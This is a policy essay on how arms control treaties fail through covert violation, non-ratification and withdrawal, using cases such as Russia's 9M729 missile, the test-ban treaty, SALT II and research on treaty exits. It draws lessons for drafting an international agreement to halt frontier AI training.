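The INF Treaty began with far better checks. It allowed on-site inspections, but only for thirteen years, and they ended in 2001. According to Coats, Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s.

| Date | Event | Time since the first tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Russia begins testing the missile, and US agencies notice | 0 |
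| Late 2011 | The US government tells Congress of its concerns | About 3 years |
| May 2013 | It raises them with Russia | About 5 years |
| January 2014 | It briefs its NATO allies | About 5½ years |
| July 2014 | It accuses Russia in public | About 6 years |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile | About 8½ years |
| November 2017 | A US official names the missile; Russia admits it exists | About 9½ years |
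| August 2019 | The US withdrawal takes effect | About 11 years |
| August 2025 | Russia drops its declared limits on deploying such missiles | About 17 years |

The treaty covered only ground-launched missiles, but it let each side test naval and air-launched ones on land from a fixed launcher used only for testing. According to Coats, Russia first flew the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which could pass for a lawful test of a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which could pass for a test of a lawful short-range weapon. Detecting the violation required establishing that both kinds of flight used the same missile.

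This helps explain why the United States was slow to reach a conclusion. Rose Gottemoeller, then a senior State Department official, told Congress in 2015 that the government had known about the cruise missile tests since 2008 but learned only later in the series that the missile was ground-launched. The government appears to have been fairly confident by late 2011.

The United States did not publicly accuse Russia until July 2014, and Russian secrecy cannot explain the last two and a half years or so of that delay. Some members of Congress suspected that the Obama administration kept quiet to protect its other arms control plans, including Senate approval of New START in 2010. The Congressional Research Service thinks the administration may have been waiting for better information, though both explanations could be true.

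Exposure may have delayed the missile's deployment. Gottemoeller argued in December 2015 that Russia had held back because deploying it would confirm the violation. Russia deployed it a year later. The United States announced work on a comparable missile only in December 2017, about six years after it became confident of the violation. NATO's foreign ministers did not jointly endorse the finding until December 2018, roughly ten years after the first tests and almost five after their first briefing.

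Russia denied any breach throughout. In late 2018 it said the missile's longest flight, in September 2017, had covered less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister at a briefing for foreign officers and journalists. The briefing did not answer the charge about flights from a fixed launcher, according to *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), on nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig's website.

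Physical evidence reached the public in 2025. *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (Reuters, 2025) reported that, according to Ukrainian officials, Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August. Reuters examined photographs of fragments marked with the missile's name, which had fallen in a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory, and the missile expert Jeffrey Lewis judged that the parts matched. A missile fired from Russia would have had to exceed the treaty's old range limit to land there. The treaty had lapsed six years earlier, so the firing did not violate it, but it is hard to reconcile with Russia's account of what the missile could do.

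### Inspectors in North Korea

Inspection can shorten the delay considerably. North Korea's inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect on 10 April 1992, and the country declared its nuclear material on 4 May. Inspectors began work that month and found inconsistencies by July. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) states that the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, eleven months after the declaration.

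North Korea declared that it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste. If both came from one campaign, they should have matched each other and fit the history of the fuel, but they did not. The waste samples pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, though the IAEA could not tell from them whether it was grams or kilograms. The false declaration helped the inspectors because it contained details that they could test in a laboratory.

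The United States also gave the agency satellite pictures of two undeclared buildings of the kind used to store nuclear waste, with trees planted to disguise them, according to a history on a United Nations website. North Korea kept the inspectors out, arguing that the sites were military and that the agency had relied on a third party's information.

The eleven months make detection look somewhat faster than it was, because North Korea largely controlled when the inspections began. It took more than six years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to bring its inspection agreement into force, and it did the declared plutonium work in the meantime. Counted from 1990, the first inconsistency appeared after about two years and the formal finding came after about three, which is still much faster than in the Soviet case.

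### Why accusers hesitate, and when they are wrong

An accuser has to decide how much of its evidence to reveal. Publishing a satellite image or a radio intercept shows the cheater what to hide next time, and publishing a human source may get that person killed. From 2014 to 2017 the United States gave the public almost no details about the Russian missile it believed violated the INF Treaty. Russia complained that there was no proof, although by 2017 American officials had privately given it the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. Keeping the missile's name secret made denial easy, and Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after a White House official, Christopher Ford, named it as the 9M729 in a speech on 29 November 2017, according to the CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*.

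Treaty definitions can also make a violation harder to prove. The INF Treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly until its fuel ran out, but a ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in tests. A cruise missile that never flew beyond 480 kilometres could therefore be illegal, although a ballistic missile with the same test record would have been legal. Proving the cruise missile violation would require estimates of the missile's fuel and weight, which are much easier to dispute than a tracked flight.

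Accusers can also lie. From 1949 the Soviet Union ran a long campaign accusing the United States of using germ weapons, most famously in the Korean War, and Leitenberg says every charge was fabricated. The United States also spread false information. After Richard Nixon ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, US agencies used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell Moscow falsely that it was secretly continuing. Leitenberg concluded from interviews that this did not affect the Soviet decision to expand its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book he wrote with Zilinskas, suggests more cautiously that it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating.

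An accuser may be sincere and still be wrong, as the United States and Britain were about Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and accept inspections. There was good reason to distrust Iraq. The IAEA had failed to spot Iraq's nuclear weapons effort before the war, according to Time's *Bomb Brigades*, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to a biological weapons programme that it had denied for four years.

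In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build nuclear ones. Part of his evidence, on mobile germ laboratories, came from an Iraqi informant in Germany who later admitted inventing it. On 7 March ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and said that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were not authentic. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The American-led team that searched the country reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

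The error arose partly because analysts took Iraq's past cheating and its obstruction of inspectors as signs that it still had weapons. Suppose that 10 of 100 states are cheating, that nine of those 10 would refuse an intrusive inspection, and that one in five honest states would also refuse, to protect military secrets or to look strong to their enemies. Nine cheating states and 18 honest ones would then refuse, so a refusal raises the chance that a state is cheating from one in ten to one in three. That would justify closer investigation, but it would be weak grounds for war on its own.

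### Counter-accusations, loopholes and open breach

Russia claimed that three American programmes violated the INF Treaty, though some of its complaints were stronger than others. It objected to American target missiles, some of which flew about 1,000 kilometres in missile defence tests. The United States replied that the treaty allowed the reuse of old rocket stages for research and that the targets had never carried weapons. Russia also argued that armed drones met the definition of a cruise missile, since they are unmanned and fly like aircraft. The United States answered that drones return, unlike cruise missiles. Both replies seem sound.

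Russia had a stronger case about the Mk-41 launchers at American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. US warships fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from launchers of the same family. The United States said that the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire them, and the Congressional Research Service judged that Russia's argument did not fit the treaty's definitions. But the treaty did not require the two versions to look different, so Russia had little means of checking the American claim. In January 2019 Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that the launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, because looking at a missile does not show how far it can fly, and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a cruise missile from a Mk-41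 launcher on land. The test did not use the Romanian equipment, but it made Russia's concern look less like a pretext.

The dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile continued after the INF Treaty ended. In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO rejected the offer because, in its view, Russia had already deployed some. On 4 August 2025 Russia dropped the promise, citing US Army launchers sent to exercises in the Philippines and Australia. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang 2025) confirms that these launchers can fire Tomahawks and that the INF Treaty would have banned that combination. The deployments were lawful because the treaty had ended. In its statement, Russia complained about an arms race but did not admit that the 9M729 had been illegal.

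A state committing a covert violation typically denies the facts but accepts that they would be illegal if true. Russia, for example, never claimed a right to a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly 2,000 kilometres. In an honest dispute over meaning, the two sides mostly agree on the facts and differ about the rule. Russia's RS-26 ballistic missile raised this kind of question. Russia flew it about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, just beyond the treaty's upper limit, and then twice flew it only about 2,050. Under the treaty, one flight beyond 5,500 kilometres made a missile intercontinental, as the chief US negotiator had told the Senate in 1988. Some American critics called the RS-26 tests cheating, but the United States never listed the missile as a violation. Russia arguably evaded the treaty's purpose, but it did so openly and within the treaty's terms.

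In an open breach, a state does not hide its conduct, as when Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending New START. Helfer calls breaches "noisy" when a state commits them to force a change in the rules. Such breaches immediately expose the state to retaliation, which a covert violator is trying to avoid.

### Judging a state by a violation it failed to hide

A proven covert violation shows that someone in power was willing to deceive treaty partners for years, and that the state could keep a large project hidden. Gorbachev lied in person about germ weapons to leaders with whom he was negotiating the end of the Cold War. Partners should therefore give little weight to such a state's assurances about anything they cannot check.

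A state that cheats on one treaty may comply with others. While the Soviet Union was hiding its germ weapons, it was carrying out the INF Treaty, under which the two sides destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The INF Treaty had on-site inspections at the time, while the Biological Weapons Convention had none. Russia appears to have begun work on the 9M729 a few years after the INF inspections ended. These are only a few cases, and the weapons differed in other ways, but they are consistent with a state complying where its partners can inspect.

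A violation also doesn't show that the whole government was involved. According to Leitenberg, Soviet military officials regularly lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about the biological weapons programme, even though Gorbachev knew it existed. Yeltsin seems to have assumed he could abolish it by decree. A new leader's sincere promise is weak evidence that the cheating has stopped if the same officers still run the laboratories.

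Lists of known violations leave out the ones that stayed hidden, and they also reflect who compiled them. The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has entries on China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention alone. Those entries depend on where American agencies look, what they can see and who decides to talk to them. If Pasechnik had not defected in 1989, Western governments might have entered the 1990s with little more than the suspicion they had held since the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

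## Non-ratification: signing without becoming bound

A state that signs a treaty but does not ratify it has not broken the treaty, because it never agreed to be bound. Its partners know from the day of signature that it is not yet bound, but they do not know whether it will ratify or how it will behave in the meantime.

### The gap between signature and legal force

The gap lasts a few months for some treaties and decades for others.

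| Treaty | Signed | In force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | May 1972 | October 1972 | 4 months |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 months |
| New START | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | July 1968 | March 1970 | 20 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | 35 months |
| START | July 1991 | December 1994 | 40 months |
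| SALT II | June 1979 | Never | |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not yet | Over 30 years |

START took so long largely because the Soviet Union collapsed five months after signing it and left nuclear weapons in four countries.

Between signing and ratification, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Lawyers have no agreed test for this, but it presumably matters whether the state can undo what it did. If a signatory to a missile treaty builds ten extra missiles, it can scrap them later and the treaty still works, but a state that tests a nuclear weapon cannot give back what it learns. In September 2016 the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly declared that a test explosion would defeat the purpose of the test-ban treaty, although the United States and China had not ratified it. A very large AI training run is more like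 a nuclear test than an extra missile, because its owner can copy the finished model and hide the copies.

The United States signed the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court in 2000. In May 2002 it ended its duty under that treaty by telling the United Nations in a short letter that it would not join. It did not have to give advance notice. A state that has ratified a treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force has the same duty, but only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed". Because the test ban has still not entered into force after thirty years, a government that ratified it in the 1990s could plausibly argue that its duty has lapsed.

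### Why states stop after signing

Sometimes a government wants a treaty but its legislature refuses to approve it. Partners learn little from this about whether the state would comply, but they learn a lot about how much its leaders can promise. They can also see how many votes the treaty fell short by.

In other cases the government never asks its legislature to ratify. The US Senate voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against the kind of climate agreement then under negotiation. Bill Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway and never submitted it to the Senate. *No False Promises* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, 2017) cites this as a case where a government made a promise it had no politically workable way to keep. Partners should discount a signature like that, even if the negotiators were sincere.

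A state may also delay ratifying until a rival does, so that it is not bound alone. This is reasonable caution in an arms treaty, and the two states can avoid this problem by ratifying on the same day. But a state that never meant to ratify can give the same reason for waiting, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart until the rival ratifies.

Finally, a government may decline to ratify because it believes it could not comply. The clearest arms control example I know of is the United States, which did not even sign the 1997 landmine ban because its plans for defending South Korea relied on mines. A state that stays out for this reason gives its partners accurate information even though doing so somewhat hurts its image, which is mild evidence that it takes the treaties it does join seriously.

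### The test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The conference that negotiated it needed consensus and could not reach it, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote on 10 September 1996, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, a doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. The United States and China signed two weeks later, on the first day they could.

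The treaty enters into force only when all 44 named states, those with nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. By September 2026, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to a Russian foreign ministry statement carried by the state news agency Sputnik (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. In its statement, Russia chiefly blames the United States for the delay.

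Clinton submitted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997, and on 13 October 1999 it received 48 of the 67 votes it needed. Opponents doubted that monitors could detect small tests and that American warheads would stay reliable without testing. China has never ratified the treaty, and outside analysts generally assume that it is waiting for the United States to do so.

The United States has nevertheless not exploded a nuclear device since September 1992, and China says it has not done so since July 1996. The United States probably gave up less under the ban, because it had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with China's 45, and had the money for elaborate computer simulations. China's restraint is therefore more striking, if its account is true.

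Russia said it revoked its ratification to match the American position, and that it would not test unless the United States did. Because the treaty was not in force, the revocation was not a withdrawal, and Russia remains a signatory.

On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said within days that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Vladimir Putin then told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. In February 2026 American officials alleged that China had carried out a test on 22 June 2020. The treaty's monitoring network had recorded two very small seismic events that day,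 twelve seconds apart, but they were too weak to identify. IPPNW's claim that all signatories comply is therefore in dispute.

If the treaty were in force, the United States could request an on-site inspection of the area to check its accusation, but it is one of the states whose failure to ratify keeps the treaty from taking effect. The monitoring network already operates because the signatories set up a preparatory body to build and run it, but inspections can't start until the treaty is in force. Non-ratification has left the ban on testing largely intact while blocking the best way to settle an accusation.

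### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. No more than 1,320 of those could have multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles. Senate approval was already in doubt when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December. In January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside, but he said the United States would observe it as long as the Soviet Union did.

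Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, yet from 1982 he followed much the same policy. In 1985 he ordered an older missile submarine dismantled, because a new one would have taken the United States over a separate limit of 1,200 launchers for missiles with multiple warheads. He also accused the Soviet Union of violations, such as testing a second new type of missile when the treaty allowed only one. In May 1986 he announced that the treaty would no longer guide American decisions, and that November the United States went over the 1,320 limit by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles. SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, so the United States stayed within this limit for longer than ratification would have required.

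But SALT II did not produce the main reduction it called for. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 launchers and bombers and did not cut them to the treaty's limit of 2,250, since that obligation depended on the treaty entering into force. The unratified treaty worked better at keeping forces near existing levels than at reducing them.

SALT II and the test ban show that a state can comply with a treaty it has not ratified, but in both cases restraint mostly meant not doing something new. An AI halt on MIRI's terms would require companies to stop training at scales they already use and governments to move chips into monitored sites. Those demands are closer to the Soviet cuts that never happened.

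Broader evidence also suggests that legal force matters less than one might expect. According to Democracy Without Borders' summary of a review of treaty effects, successful treaties worked mainly through norms and socialisation, while ratification had much smaller effects and entry into force had none. The review covered many kinds of treaty, so it is only indirect evidence about arms control.

### Ratification as a screen

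One theory is that ratification separates reliable states from unreliable ones. If a treaty really commits its members, governments that expect not to comply should stay out. The members' good record would then partly reflect who joined, and a refusal to ratify would be a useful warning. The opposing theory is that promises are easy to make, so governments make them whether or not they expect to keep them. Hafner-Burton and colleagues give the example of Russia, which has joined 11 of 18 global human rights treaties and openly violates them.

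To test these theories, Hafner-Burton and colleagues ran an experiment with 95 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials. On average, they had 22 years of relevant experience. Each participant read about a proposed trade agreement. A random half read that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, and the other half read that there was no formal punishment. They then rated how likely they would be to sign. Next, the researchers told everyone there was a 50 per cent chance the United States would fail to comply, reminded them that this could damage its credibility, and asked again.

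Willingness to sign fell by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, or roughly 15 percentage points. Most participants initially put their chance of signing above 60 per cent, and afterwards most put it below that. Formal punishment increased the drop by about three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Participants who gave more weight to the future were more put off by the risk of failure, which fits a concern for long-term reputation, although the experiment did not vary patience.

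The experiment supports the screening theory, but the effect looks weak. Suppose that 50 governments are confident of complying with a treaty and 50 see an even chance of failing. If 75 per cent of the confident governments and 60 per cent of the doubtful ones join, the treaty gains about 38 confident members and 30 doubtful ones. Doubtful governments then make up 44 per cent of the members, compared with 50 per cent of the original group. The real effect could be larger or smaller, since the participants were Americans considering an imaginary trade deal, and nobody would have held them to their answers. They also rated their willingness to sign, which is an earlier and easier step than ratification.

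### Substitutes for ratification

Governments that cannot ratify a treaty, or do not want to wait, have several alternatives.

| Instrument | Who has to approve it in the United States | Binding under international law? | How a state can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two thirds of the Senate | Yes | Under its exit clause |
| Congressional-executive agreement | President and a majority of both houses, often through an earlier law | Yes | Under its exit clause |
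| Sole executive agreement | President alone, within the president's own powers | Yes | Under its exit clause |
| Political commitment | President alone | No | At any time |
| Provisional application of a treaty | President, if existing law gives enough authority | Yes | By announcing that it will not join, unless the states agreed otherwise |

The labels in the first three rows matter only inside the United States. International law treats all three as treaties. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) followed 7,966 American agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012 to see whether the three differ in practice. About 5 per cent of the agreements, and only 1 per cent of those on defence, were treaties in the American sense.

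Treaties lasted much longer than executive agreements. Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15 per cent chance of ending within the period studied if it was made as a treaty, against 50 per cent if it was made as an executive agreement. The difference remained after he allowed for the subject, the partner country, the president and the president's support in Congress. Nyarko's explanation is that Senate approval is hard to obtain, so a president who seeks it shows greater commitment. If so, the gap should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate. It was only slightly wider, and Nyarko calls that evidence preliminary.

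His results do not show that a halt would last longer if the Senate approved it, because presidents may choose treaties for arrangements they already expect to last. An agreement also counts as ended if it expires, as START did in 2009, and one that remains legally in force may not be obeyed. Partners still care about the form of an agreement. In 2002 George W. Bush would have settled for an informal understanding on cutting nuclear warheads, but Putin wanted a formal treaty and got one.

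Political commitments are quicker to make and easier to drop. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) argues that such commitments increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment, and no notice period applied when Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving it.

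States applied the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe provisionally from July 1992 until it entered into force that November. Russia also applied the Energy Charter Treaty provisionally after signing it in 1994, but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal decided that the treaty had nevertheless bound Russia, and ordered it to pay more than $50 billion to former owners of the oil company Yukos.

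### Racing before a halt takes effect

States have rushed to finish work that a ban was about to forbid. In August 1958 the United States offered to stop nuclear testing from 31 October, then carried out 37 tests in the seven weeks before that date. France carried out six tests in 1995 and 1996 before signing the test-ban treaty. China announced its last test on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before signing the same treaty.

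Finke warns that if AI developers expected an agreement to expire on a known date, they could spend the time beforehand preparing to speed up. A known starting date creates a similar problem, which MIRI's draft makes worse. Under the draft, a model trained before the agreement enters into force is subject only to a limit on further training, so its owner could keep it, run it and train it with up to another 10^23 operations. The draft's training limit is far below the scale that leading companies already use, so a government would have little reason to keep to it before it took effect.

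Suppose the United States and China sign a halt that enters into force ten months later, as New START did. The United States begins seven months ahead, and each country advances at the same speed unless it stops.

| | China stops at signature | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stops at signature** | US 7 months ahead | China 3 months ahead |
| **United States continues** | US 17 months ahead | US 7 months ahead, with both 10 months further on |

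Whatever the other country does, each ends up ten months further ahead of it, or less far behind, by continuing than by stopping. The halt would then preserve their relative positions for years, so a lead at that moment is unusually valuable. If both continue, neither gains on the other, and both are ten months closer to the superintelligence they agreed not to build. Leaders who truly feared it might stop anyway, but each would have to believe that the other was equally afraid.

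In a ten-month gap, a country that built a data centre in four months, Finke's figure for the fastest so far, would have six months left to use it. With 100,000 H100 chips running at half their rated speed, it could complete about 8 × 10^26 operations, or 800 times the future limit. Training methods would also improve. At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a run at the legal maximum after ten months would be equivalent to one 2.5 times as large on the day of signature. After a 40-month gap like START's, it would be equivalent to one almost 40 times as large.

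The earlier version of MIRI's draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no article on ratification, entry into force or provisional application. The simplest remedy would be to apply the training limits provisionally from the day of signature. A country that kept training above them would then be breaking the agreement, whereas without provisional application it probably would not be. The text should also require notice before either country stops applying the limits, because the default rule requires no advance notice.

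Provisional application would still leave a gap in monitoring if it kept the draft's timetable, which gives governments 120 days to register their large chip clusters. In that time the same 100,000 chips could perform about 500 times as much computation as the limit allows. The earlier draft requires owners to switch off chips if inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing. Applied from the first day, this rule would close most of the gap at declared sites, but it would also cut off the AI services that run there. Hidden sites would remain a problem, so Scher and colleagues advise governments to use intelligence to locate each other's clusters before the agreement enters into force.

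A US president may need a new law to limit private companies' training. If Congress has to pass one, provisional application would save less time than it seems to, and the two governments might have to begin with a political commitment. Scher and colleagues' illustrative path to a halt begins with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by advance notice of large training runs. SALT II suggests that such a commitment can last several years if each side can see what the other is doing.

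Drafters could also reduce the reward for racing by requiring that any model trained above the limit after signature be deleted once the agreement enters into force. This would work for models that a company had already released or declared, but much less well for secret ones, because nobody can prove that the last copy is gone.

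## How partners react to each kind of failure: the evidence

A government thinking of leaving a treaty, cheating on it or not ratifying it has to guess how other governments will respond. If they would refuse to make further agreements with it, it has a reason to keep promises that have become inconvenient. Political scientists have argued for decades about how strong this reason is. They now have good data on lawful withdrawal and some experiments on violations, but very little on non-ratification.

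### Three accounts of what withdrawal costs

According to the most sceptical account, withdrawal does no damage of its own. States sign agreements while their interests coincide. Diverging interests then lead them both to leave old treaties and to sign fewer new ones.

A more common account is that withdrawal hurts a government's reputation by showing that ratification won't keep it in a treaty for long. Withdrawals are public, so any state can become warier of that government, including states that never belonged to the treaty.

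In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt proposes instead that withdrawal damages a state's relations only with the members it leaves behind, which bear any losses and have to defend the treaty in public against a former partner. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, for example, Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust. Australia, which had no part in the deal, expressed regret, but its prime minister pointed out that Donald Trump had long promised to leave.

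The three accounts lead to different predictions about how willing other states will be to make agreements with the leaver.

| Account | Before the withdrawal | Treaty members afterwards | Non-members afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By-product | Already falling | No extra fall | No extra fall |
| General reputation | No change | Fall | Fall |
| Damaged relations | No change | Fall | No change |

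Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that a state has a single reputation. States keep some treaties much better than others, and partners who notice this would be foolish to rely on an average. In their model, the burden of complying with a treaty varies over time, and a state complies as long as the treaty's value to it exceeds the burden at that time.

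Suppose a state values one arms treaty at 10 and another at 3, and a hostile neighbour's build-up raises the burden of complying with each from 2 to 5. The state will break the second treaty and keep the first. If the burden had risen to 12, it would have broken both. Anyone who sees it break the treaty it values at 10 should expect it to break the other one too, but a state that breaks the treaty it values at 3 may still keep the first. Its partners in an air travel agreement learn nothing in either case, because the neighbour's weapons do not affect the burden of complying with that agreement.

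By this reasoning, the 2025 withdrawals from the landmine ban should worry the leaving states' partners in other weapons treaties, but not their trading partners. Downs and Jones make an exception for new states, because partners have little else to judge them by. They also distinguish retaliation, which punishes a state for what it did, from a change in its reputation, which is a change in what partners expect it to do next, though the two can look the same from outside.

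### What happened after 222 withdrawals

To test the three accounts, Schmidt collected 74,255 ratifications and 1,430 withdrawals from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. In 572 of the withdrawals, one state left while the others stayed bound. He focused on the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave its treaty, because one exit makes others more likely and partners may expect the later ones.

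For the ten years before and the ten years after each exit, Schmidt counted how many treaties each other state ratified per year that the exiting state already belonged to. In 1975, for instance, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States that year was four. The score reflects the other states' decisions, so the exiting state would not directly lower it by losing interest in signing treaties.

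He then matched each member of the abandoned treaty with non-members that had similar national power, levels of democracy, and trade and treaty ties with the country that left over the previous four years. His estimate is the change among members minus the change among similar non-members. For example, if members' ratifications fell from 2 a year to 1.7 while non-members' fell from 2 to 1.9, he would attribute a fall of 0.2 a year to the exit.

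Over the seven years starting with the announcement, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer treaties with the state that left than they otherwise would have. The shortfall was 5.3 per cent one year after the exit and 9.8 per cent after four years. Non-members did not change their behaviour.

The average treaty had about 25 members, each of which had been joining the leaver in 2.1 treaties a year. At that rate, they would have made about 368 ratifications in seven years. Schmidt's estimate implies that withdrawal reduces this by 29, or a little over one treaty per member. That is a real loss, but a government that badly wanted to leave would probably accept it.

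Schmidt also repeated the analysis as if each exit had happened two years earlier, and found no significant fall before the real date. This counts against the by-product account. It does not rule out that a new government changed its whole foreign policy and left the treaty in the same year, but to explain the result, that change would have to put off the treaty's members and not similar outsiders.

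The damage spread to other subjects mainly when the exit directly hurt the remaining members. Schmidt grouped security and economic treaties together because leaving one directly hurts the other members, and human rights and environmental treaties together because the harm is more diffuse. After either kind of exit, members cut back on new treaties within the same group. After an exit from a security or economic treaty, they also ratified fewer human rights and environmental treaties with the leaver. Exits from human rights and environmental treaties had a much weaker effect on security and economic ones. The spread between groups also shrank when Schmidt removed treaties that belonged to both, so it is less certain than the main result.

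Members reacted more strongly to prominent exits, such as when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, or when the treaty was the founding charter of an international organisation. Major powers therefore do not seem to be exempt from these reactions.

Partners reacted in different ways when France withdrew from NATO's agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966. Lyndon Johnson ordered his officials not to retaliate. Even so, when Charles de Gaulle told the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that American troops had to leave France, Rusk asked whether that included the dead ones in military cemeteries. Senior American and West German officials also sought tougher terms from France in later negotiations. Outside the alliance, Japanese officials seem to have made no public comment on the crisis in its first two months, and the Soviet ambassador in Paris offered France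 a treaty.

Across all his cases, Schmidt found that a change of leader made little difference. France may be an exception. Its treaty-making with its allies recovered by 1972, two years after de Gaulle's death, which could mean that they blamed him rather than the country.

### The limits of the treaty record

Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. The finding that the effects of costly exits spread across subjects therefore rests almost entirely on economic agreements. Schmidt excluded bilateral treaties because the records often do not show which side ended them, and a later fall in cooperation could come from either side. His sample therefore omits the American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It also includes nothing after 2010.

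His data also contain no hidden violations and no cases in which a state stopped complying without giving notice. All but two of the 222 exits matched the timing in the treaty's withdrawal clause. The results show what happens to states that leave by the rules, but not whether states that cheat do worse.

The records also do not give states' reasons for leaving. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a doctoral dissertation, separates states that leave to reject a treaty's norms from states that leave to escape the consequences of a violation. Partners would presumably react differently to the two, but Schmidt's average combines them, along with exits from obsolete treaties that nobody minded. He expects these harmless exits to make the average smaller than the effect of a serious one.

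Counting ratifications is only a rough measure of how partners react. A state's decision to join a treaty with a hundred members usually has little to do with any one of them. Partners may also keep signing agreements with an unreliable state but insist on more inspections or better terms, which Helfer lists as a normal response to a damaged reputation. In security matters they may respond in other ways, such as arming themselves. Blandford (2011), in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, objects to measuring the cost of a violation only by the violator's exclusion from future treaties, because other states may come to see the violator as a threat.

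Research on international organisations supports Schmidt's main finding and identifies other harms to states that withdraw. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that analysts rate a state as a greater political risk after it leaves an organisation, and investors have less confidence in it. The state is also less likely to win an elected seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with it. The direct economic losses are small on average, partly because states tend to leave organisations they can do without.

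Partners also respond to threats to leave, sometimes by making concessions. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) reports that states carry out only about a tenth of these threats. In 2018 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. The administration obtained lower costs for the United States and cancelled the exit before the waiting period ended.

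### Comparing exit, non-ratification and breach

Helfer's 2005 article contains the clearest attempt to rank all three failures. His conjecture about occasional and repeated withdrawals also covers non-ratification. Under it, a rare refusal to ratify would damage a state's reputation about as much as a rare withdrawal, and much less than a breach. Repeated refusals would do about as much damage as a record of violations, especially if the state helped to write the treaties it rejects.

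His main example is the United States, which by 2005 had stayed out of eight widely ratified agreements, including the Kyoto Protocol and the landmine ban, and had left a ninth. He attributes part of the resentment to American power and part to a feeling that the country was benefiting from other states' restraint without sharing the burden.

He also considers states that threaten to leave in order to get better terms. If a state is only trying to reopen a bargain it had accepted, he expects its reputation to suffer much as it would from a violation. If circumstances have changed unexpectedly, partners should be more understanding, particularly if the state uses the notice period to explain itself.

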